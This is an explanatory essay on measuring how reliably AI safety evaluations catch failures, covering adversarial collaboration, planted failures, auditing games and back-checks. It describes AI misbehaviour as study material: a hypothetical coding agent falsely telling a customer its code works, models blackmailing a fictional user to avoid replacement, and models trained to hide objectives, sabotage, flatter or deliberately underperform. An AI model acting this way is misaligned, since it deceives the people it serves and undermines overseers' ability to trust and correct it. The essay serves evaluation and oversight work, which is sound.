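Mellers and colleagues published a protocol based on their experience, and a safety team could adapt it to settle a dispute in about a week. Each side writes down what result would change its mind. They then agree on one test, a third party runs it, and both sides sign a report that records any remaining disagreement.

Suppose that, under the coding agent's release plan, one confirmed case of deliberately deceiving a customer stops the release. In one transcript, the agent has to repair a payment program and run 50 checks on it. Three checks fail. The agent edits the code and runs the checks again, and the screen shows 50 passes. The agent writes in its reasoning that the time on the result "looks off", then tells the customer that everything works. But the test environment had mistakenly displayed an old result, and the three checks still fail.

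A red-teamer says the agent was deceptive because it noticed something wrong and kept quiet, but an engineer who built the agent blames a test bug because the screen showed 50 passes. Rereading the transcript won't settle the disagreement, so they agree to replay the task from just before the second set of checks. In 100 runs, the agent sees the same misleading screen. In another 100, the screen also includes a plain statement that the result is from the day before and that nobody has checked the new code.

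Before the test, each side fills in its column:

| | Red-teamer | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The agent knew the result was old | The agent believed the result |
| Prediction for the labelled screen | At least 10 false reports of success in 100 | At most 2 in 100 |
| What would change my mind | 2 or fewer | 10 or more |
| What I would then conclude | I read too much into one remark | The agent misleads customers even when it has been told the truth |

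They also agree on what each result will mean. If there are 10 or more false reports, the failure stands and the release stops. If there are two or fewer, they attribute the transcript to the bug. Anything in between is unclear, and the agent needs further testing before release. Mellers and colleagues let each side propose another experiment after seeing the first results. A release schedule may not leave time for that, so the rule for an unclear result matters more here.

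The unlabelled runs act as a control. If the agent rarely claimed success in those runs, even with the misleading screen, the replay would not have reproduced the original behaviour, and a low count with the label would be weak evidence that the label had an effect.

Before the test, both sides should agree on a third party with no stake in the result. The third party runs the replays and keeps the data. Graders who don't know which screen the agent saw then decide whether each final message claims success. At two minutes per message, the grading takes less than seven hours.

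Suppose the agent claims success in 83 of the unlabelled runs and 14 of the labelled ones. Under the agreed rule, the failure stands. The red-teamer concedes that the misleading screen explains most of the false reports. The engineer concedes that the agent sometimes reports success when the screen shows otherwise, but suspects carelessness and still thinks the original transcript shows an honest mistake. Both sign the results, and each writes up to 300 words on what they still dispute. The board can act on the rule without deciding who is right about the agent's motives.

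Anthropic published its own assessment in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), together with an internal review and an independent review by METR. This is similar to the protocol, except that in the protocol both sides commit themselves before they see the result.

Either side could try to delay the process until the release date passes or the other side gives up. Mellers and colleagues recommend fixed deadlines and let the arbiter publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate, as long as the report explains what happened. Allowing two days to agree on the test and one day each to run it, grade the messages and write the report would fit within the two-week hold on the coding agent's release.

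### Which disputes justify the cost

A third blind grader can settle most disagreements about a transcript in ten minutes. If the coding agent has 36 failures, it still fails when one is removed. If it has 21, removing one would let it pass, so the same dispute could justify a week's work. More work could also be justified if many transcripts had the same alleged cause. In an earlier example, a team turned a fail into a pass by attributing 16 of the 36 failures to bugs. If all 16 depended on one supposed bug, a single test for that bug could decide the verdict.

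The protocol doesn't help when the two sides expect the same result. A red-teamer and an engineer might agree that the agent causes serious damage in 0.9% of runs, yet disagree about whether that is acceptable. They need the board to decide how much risk to take, since an experiment can't determine that.

A longer adversarial collaboration makes more sense for questions that come up with every new model. One is whether scheming evaluations, which test whether a model secretly acts against its overseers' wishes, reveal real tendencies or just reflect how researchers set up the test. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a dispute that followed a UK AISI report criticising many of these studies for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Aengus Lynch, who led a study in which models blackmailed a fictional user, said the researchers had kept closing off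 the models' other options until the harmful one looked best. Lynch defended this as a way to show people the risks, and pointed out that the models could still have accepted being replaced.

Critics and defenders of such studies could agree on a set of scenarios, each predict when the blackmail would stop, and then restore the harmless options one at a time. The study might take months, but it could inform many release decisions. It would need a strict deadline, because a project as slow as Cogitate would report on models no longer in use.

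## Measuring how many failures evaluators miss

A failure that every grader misses causes no disagreement and doesn't appear in the report. A developer that has blinded its graders and fixed its rules therefore can't tell from the failure count whether these steps helped. A count of 17 could mean that the graders found all 17 real failures, or that they missed 23 of 40.

### Planting known failures

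A *planted failure* is a transcript with a known failure, mixed in to see whether the evaluation catches it. Suppose the key-holder, who codes the transcripts for blind grading, secretly adds 50 of them to the coding agent's 2,000. The interested team from the earlier example handles them like the rest. Its grader flags 35, its reviewers blame bugs in the test for 14 of those, and 21 are still counted as failures at the end. The detection rate is 21 ÷ 50, or 42%. The key-holder then takes the plants out of the total, which leaves the 17 failures the team would have reported anyway:

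estimated real failures = reported failures ÷ detection rate = 17 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 40

That is 2% of the transcripts, so the model fails after all.

The planted cases have to go through the whole process, including the re-check for bugs. If the key-holder had looked only at the grader's marks, the detection rate would have seemed to be 70% and the estimate would have been 24.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a real case in which a grader noticed failures but the final results left them out. The case involved an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one set of 220 conversations, an AI judge wrote down a suspected bug in 125. All 220 still passed, because the automatic check that decided passes and fails didn't use the judge's notes or scores. Testing only the judge would not have revealed this problem.

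### How far to trust the corrected number

Fifty planted failures give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. The 95% interval around 42% runs from about 29% to 56%. The 17 reported failures could therefore mean anywhere from 30 to 58 real ones, and the model fails at any number in that range.

This range doesn't account for chance variation in the 17 failures caught. A team that catches 42% of failures on average might catch 12 out of 40 one week and 22 the next. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for an interval that allows for both kinds of chance. With these numbers and no false alarms, the interval for the agent's failure rate on tasks like these is about 1.1% to 3.5%, so even the lower end is slightly above the 1% limit.

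The correction gets much less useful as detection gets worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the grader is weak. The table shows what happens with 40 real failures and 50 plants, ignoring luck in the number reported:

| Plants counted | Detection rate | 95% interval | Failures reported | Estimated real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
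| 45 | 90% | 79% to 96% | 36 | 38 to 46 |
| 21 | 42% | 29% to 56% | 17 | 30 to 58 |
| 5 | 10% | 4% to 21% | 4 | 19 to 92 |

In the last row, the model might pass or might be more than four times over the limit. A team with a detection rate that low should fix its grading and start again.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction doesn't work when the reported count is zero, because zero divided by any detection rate is still zero. In one batch, their automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers had confirmed 23 distinct defects. An evaluator that detects 10% of failures would have an 11% chance (0.9²¹) of reporting none when there were 21, enough to fail the coding agent.

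The estimate of 40 also assumes that the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones. The true number is higher if the planted failures are easier to spot, and lower if they are harder. But for the agent to pass, the team would have to have caught about 85% of real failures, twice the rate for planted ones. That seems unlikely, so we can be more confident that the agent fails than that the number is 40.

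False alarms are a bigger threat to the verdict. The general formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, is:

real rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable transcripts that the team counts as failures. If it were 0.5%, the real failure rate would be (0.85 − 0.5) ÷ (42 − 0.5), or 0.84%, and the agent would pass. Such a small false alarm rate matters because acceptable transcripts outnumber failures by about 49 to 1.

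Measuring a rate of 0.5% by planting harmless cases would take many hundreds of them. Having graders without a stake re-read the 17 reported failures is easier and takes about three hours. The verdict would change only if they rejected at least nine of the 17.

### Making plants hard to recognise

Graders who know which transcripts are planted will read those more carefully. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, has faced this problem since 2015, when it began mixing fake cases into its analysts' work. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that analysts had completed 901 of these cases by the end of 2018 and recognised only 51 as fake.

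The laboratory's quality division, which is separate from the sections it tests, prepared its test requests carefully. It studied how real requests were usually packaged and worded, invented names and driving licence numbers, and got case numbers from the police's own system. A police officer had to send the test requests, because analysts could see who the sender was.

Someone who writes a planted transcript by hand will probably get the agent's style wrong. The key-holder could instead tell the agent to misbehave on an ordinary task, then delete that instruction and any mention of it from the transcript. Confirmed failures from older versions of the agent would also work if they look enough like the current version's transcripts.

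Graders should be able to report suspected plants, to check whether the plants stayed secret. Suppose they correctly identify eight of the 50 plants, and had counted all eight as failures. Excluding those eight lowers the detection rate to 13 out of 42, or 31%, and raises the estimated number of real failures from 40 to about 55.

Planted failures could also encourage graders to flag anything odd, especially if a low score has consequences for them. The key-holder can add transcripts that look alarming but are harmless, and report how often graders flag those too.

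### What airports have learned

Airports have far more experience with planted tests than AI developers do. Software at many security checkpoints projects a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then records whether the screener reports it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared them with about 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through.

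Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. But the average detection rate in the covert tests was 79%, lower than the rate for planted images. Some planted images look artificial, and screeners may have learned to recognize the images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of them every year. Planted images were therefore a good way to compare screeners, but they overstated how many real threats the screeners would find.

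An AI developer should expect a similar gap, and can reduce it by writing new planted failures for every evaluation and dropping the types that almost everyone catches. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

They also found that it took about 100 planted images per screener to separate the better screeners from the worse ones with modest reliability, and nearly twice as many once most screeners were doing well. With 50 plants shared among five graders, each grader sees about ten. That is enough to get a rough idea of how the team is doing, but not to learn much about any one grader.

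Plants can improve detection as well as measure it, because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. Adding 50 plants to the coding agent's transcripts raises the share with a failure from 2% to 4.4%. This may keep the graders more alert, but a detection rate measured with plants may therefore not apply to an evaluation without them. Graders shouldn't learn which transcripts were planted until the grading is finished. At the airport, screeners got this feedback immediately. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no projected image.

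### Planting a whole model

A planted transcript can test graders, but not whether red-teamers would have produced that transcript. Researchers test this with an *auditing game*, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores from its training process and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. With only four teams, the success rate for similar teams could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 95%.

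More games would narrow that range, but people can't replay a game once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can replay the same game as often as researchers like, starting afresh each time. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled many agents' findings found it in 42%. Another agent found seven of ten faults planted in test models.

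Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. The average success rate across tools was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest, and the groups differed only in how the researchers trained them. The detection rate for planted behaviours therefore depends a lot on the training method. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is well behind current models, so the absolute numbers are probably out of date.

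Anthropic has also tried the method on its own release process. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a game in which researchers trained three of five models to sabotage the company's work. An AI agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs, and got all five right.

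The AI agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on single transcripts nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but the agent lost this information when it combined thousands of notes. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. If Anthropic had tested only the grading of single transcripts, it would have missed this weakness.

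These saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, so Treutlein and colleagues present the result as a basic test. The game also provides little evidence about how stakes affect judgment, because the researcher knew that some of the models might be saboteurs and would not lose a release by identifying them. A developer could test this more realistically by occasionally sending a faulty model through its ordinary release process. Only a few people, all outside the evaluation team, would know about the fault, and they would have to make sure the model was not released.

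### Back-checking the transcripts that passed

After the team has counted 17 of the coding agent's 2,000 transcripts as failures, 23 more failures remain among the other 1,983. A developer can look for real missed failures like these, without planting any, by having someone without a stake repeat a random sample of the judgments, as with the pollution readings in Gujarat.

Suppose such graders re-read 300 of the 1,983 transcripts and catch 90% of the failures they come across. The sample will contain three or four hidden failures on average, and the chance that they find none is:

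(1 − 0.9 × 300 ÷ 1,983)²³ ≈ 3%

If they find three, the estimate for all 1,983 transcripts is 3 × (1,983 ÷ 300) ÷ 0.9, or about 22 hidden failures. Adding the 17 already counted gives a total of 39. The 95% interval for the total is wide, from about 25 to 81, but the model fails at every value in that range. Re-reading 300 transcripts takes 50 hours at ten minutes each.

Confirming a pass with a back-check is much harder. With 17 failures already counted, four hidden ones would be enough to fail the agent. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, the graders would have to re-read about 1,160 transcripts. A developer that re-reads 300 and finds no failures therefore doesn't have enough evidence to announce that the model is safe.

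The back-checkers can save time by also reading the transcripts most likely to contain missed failures. The grader flagged about 11 of the 23 missed failures, but the reviewers blamed them on bugs. Re-reading those 11 takes less than two hours. If graders recognised ten of them as failures, the count would rise to 27 and the agent would fail. The graders should get these transcripts mixed in with others so that they don't know which ones a colleague has dismissed. The random sample is still necessary to find the 12 failures that the grader never flagged.

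### When people disagree about what a failure is

A detection rate depends on which answers count as correct. Examiners in the Houston laboratory's firearms section compare bullets and cartridge cases to see whether the same gun fired them. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 51 planted cases, no examiner declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one.

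But the examiners called the result inconclusive in 225 of the 529 comparisons of items fit to compare (43%). (The paper gives 40.3% because it divides by all 558 comparisons, including 29 of items unfit to compare.) They called 31% of the true matches inconclusive, and 74% of the pairs from different guns. The laboratory counted an inconclusive answer as acceptable, partly because it had deliberately submitted some poor evidence. By that definition the examiners made no errors, but they failed to reach the right answer in 43% of the comparisons that had one.

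The same could easily happen with transcripts. If graders count 21 of the 50 plants as failures and mark another ten "unclear", the detection rate is 42% or 62%, depending on whether "unclear" counts as a catch. The evaluation plan should specify which in advance. An "unclear" could reasonably count as a catch if it leads to a closer look by someone without a stake, but it is a miss if it drops out of the failure count.

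Lee and colleagues assume that people can agree on the right label, or have a procedure for settling disagreements. A key-holder could meet this assumption by planting only failures that several independent experts agree on. But those failures will mostly be blatant, and an evaluator's stake probably has the most effect on judgments of ambiguous ones, so the test would overstate how well the team catches failures.

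### Comparing graders with and without a stake

Researchers can measure the effect of a stake without knowing the right answers. Suppose an employee and an outsider each grade the same 100 ambiguous transcripts from the coding agent and disagree about 20. If they differed only by chance, each would be the more lenient grader about ten times. If the employee is more lenient in 16, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time.

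The employee may still differ from the outsider in other ways, such as knowing more about the software. A second comparison, using a rival's model, helps to separate the stake from everything else:

effect of the stake = (employees' rate − outsiders' rate on the employer's model) − (employees' rate − outsiders' rate on the rival's model)

Suppose employees flag 70% of a set of failures from their own company's model and 85% of a similar set from a rival's, while outsiders flag 90% of both. The estimated effect of the employees' stake is (70 − 90) − (85 − 90), or −15 percentage points. The other 5 points of the 20-point gap on their own company's model probably reflect a general difference in strictness or skill. Prior beliefs about the models could still account for some of the 15 points, even if the developer gave all the employees the same transcripts and told a random half that the transcripts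 came from a rival.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs screening at US airports, has made a rough version of this comparison on a large scale. It had local airport staff and headquarters staff carry out the same undercover tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, examined more than 15,000 of these tests. At passenger checkpoints, local testers recorded higher detection rates than headquarters testers in all three six-month periods, and the gap exceeded the TSA's own limit. The gap for checked baggage was within the limit. The exact rates are classified.

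Local testers were checking the airports where they worked, but a wish for good results may explain only part of the gap. Their results could also have been too high, without any cheating, because screeners recognised the tests. GAO watched tests at one airport where the official in charge stood at the checkpoint, which may have warned the screeners. At another, a screener said that staff often recognised a test because the same bag came through every time.

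Screeners did much worse when outsiders tried to get items past them. In 2015, ABC News reported that US screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests by undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security. Fortune (2017) reported a failure rate of around 80% in later tests. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 79% detection rate at the European airport, which ran its own covert tests, because the items and methods differed. But an AI developer that chooses which failures to plant could make its own test too easy, so it should let someone else choose them.

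### Results just inside the limit

Once many evaluations have used the same threshold, reviewers can spot a problem in the results without re-reading any transcripts. If teams look for bugs only until a model passes, failure counts will cluster just below the limit, as the false pollution readings did in Gujarat.

To check for this, a regulator could compare how many evaluations fall in equal ranges on either side of the limit. Suppose 12 evaluations ended with 15 to 20 counted failures and only two with 21 to 26. If each evaluation were equally likely to fall in either range, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Honest retraining can produce the same pattern, so blind graders could re-grade the 12 that narrowly passed. Lenient grading would be the better explanation if most of the new counts were above 20, and retraining would be if most stayed at 20 or below.

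This check needs many results, because a single one, such as the estimate of 1.97 against Anthropic's threshold of 2, can't show bunching. A developer that releases a few models a year would have to wait a long time for 14 close cases, so regulators would do better to pool results from several developers.

### Failures that nobody can recognise

The measured detection rate covers only failures that people can recognise. People can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of, back-checkers will miss any they don't recognise, and two graders with the same blind spot will agree with each other. If the coding agent hid a flaw in a program so well that no grader understood it, the failure would be missing from the team's count, the back-check and the comparison by stake.

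A model can also fail without leaving evidence in the transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an auditing game in which some models deliberately underperformed. Investigators who could not examine the models' internal workings could not identify which ones were underperforming.

Developers who keep the transcripts can find some of these failures later. When a new kind of failure comes to light after release, graders who now know what to look for can search the old test runs for it. If they find it, the original graders missed a failure they could have caught, and the key-holder has a realistic example to plant in the next evaluation. If they don't find it, the tests probably never gave the model an opportunity or a reason to fail that way, and better grading would not have helped.
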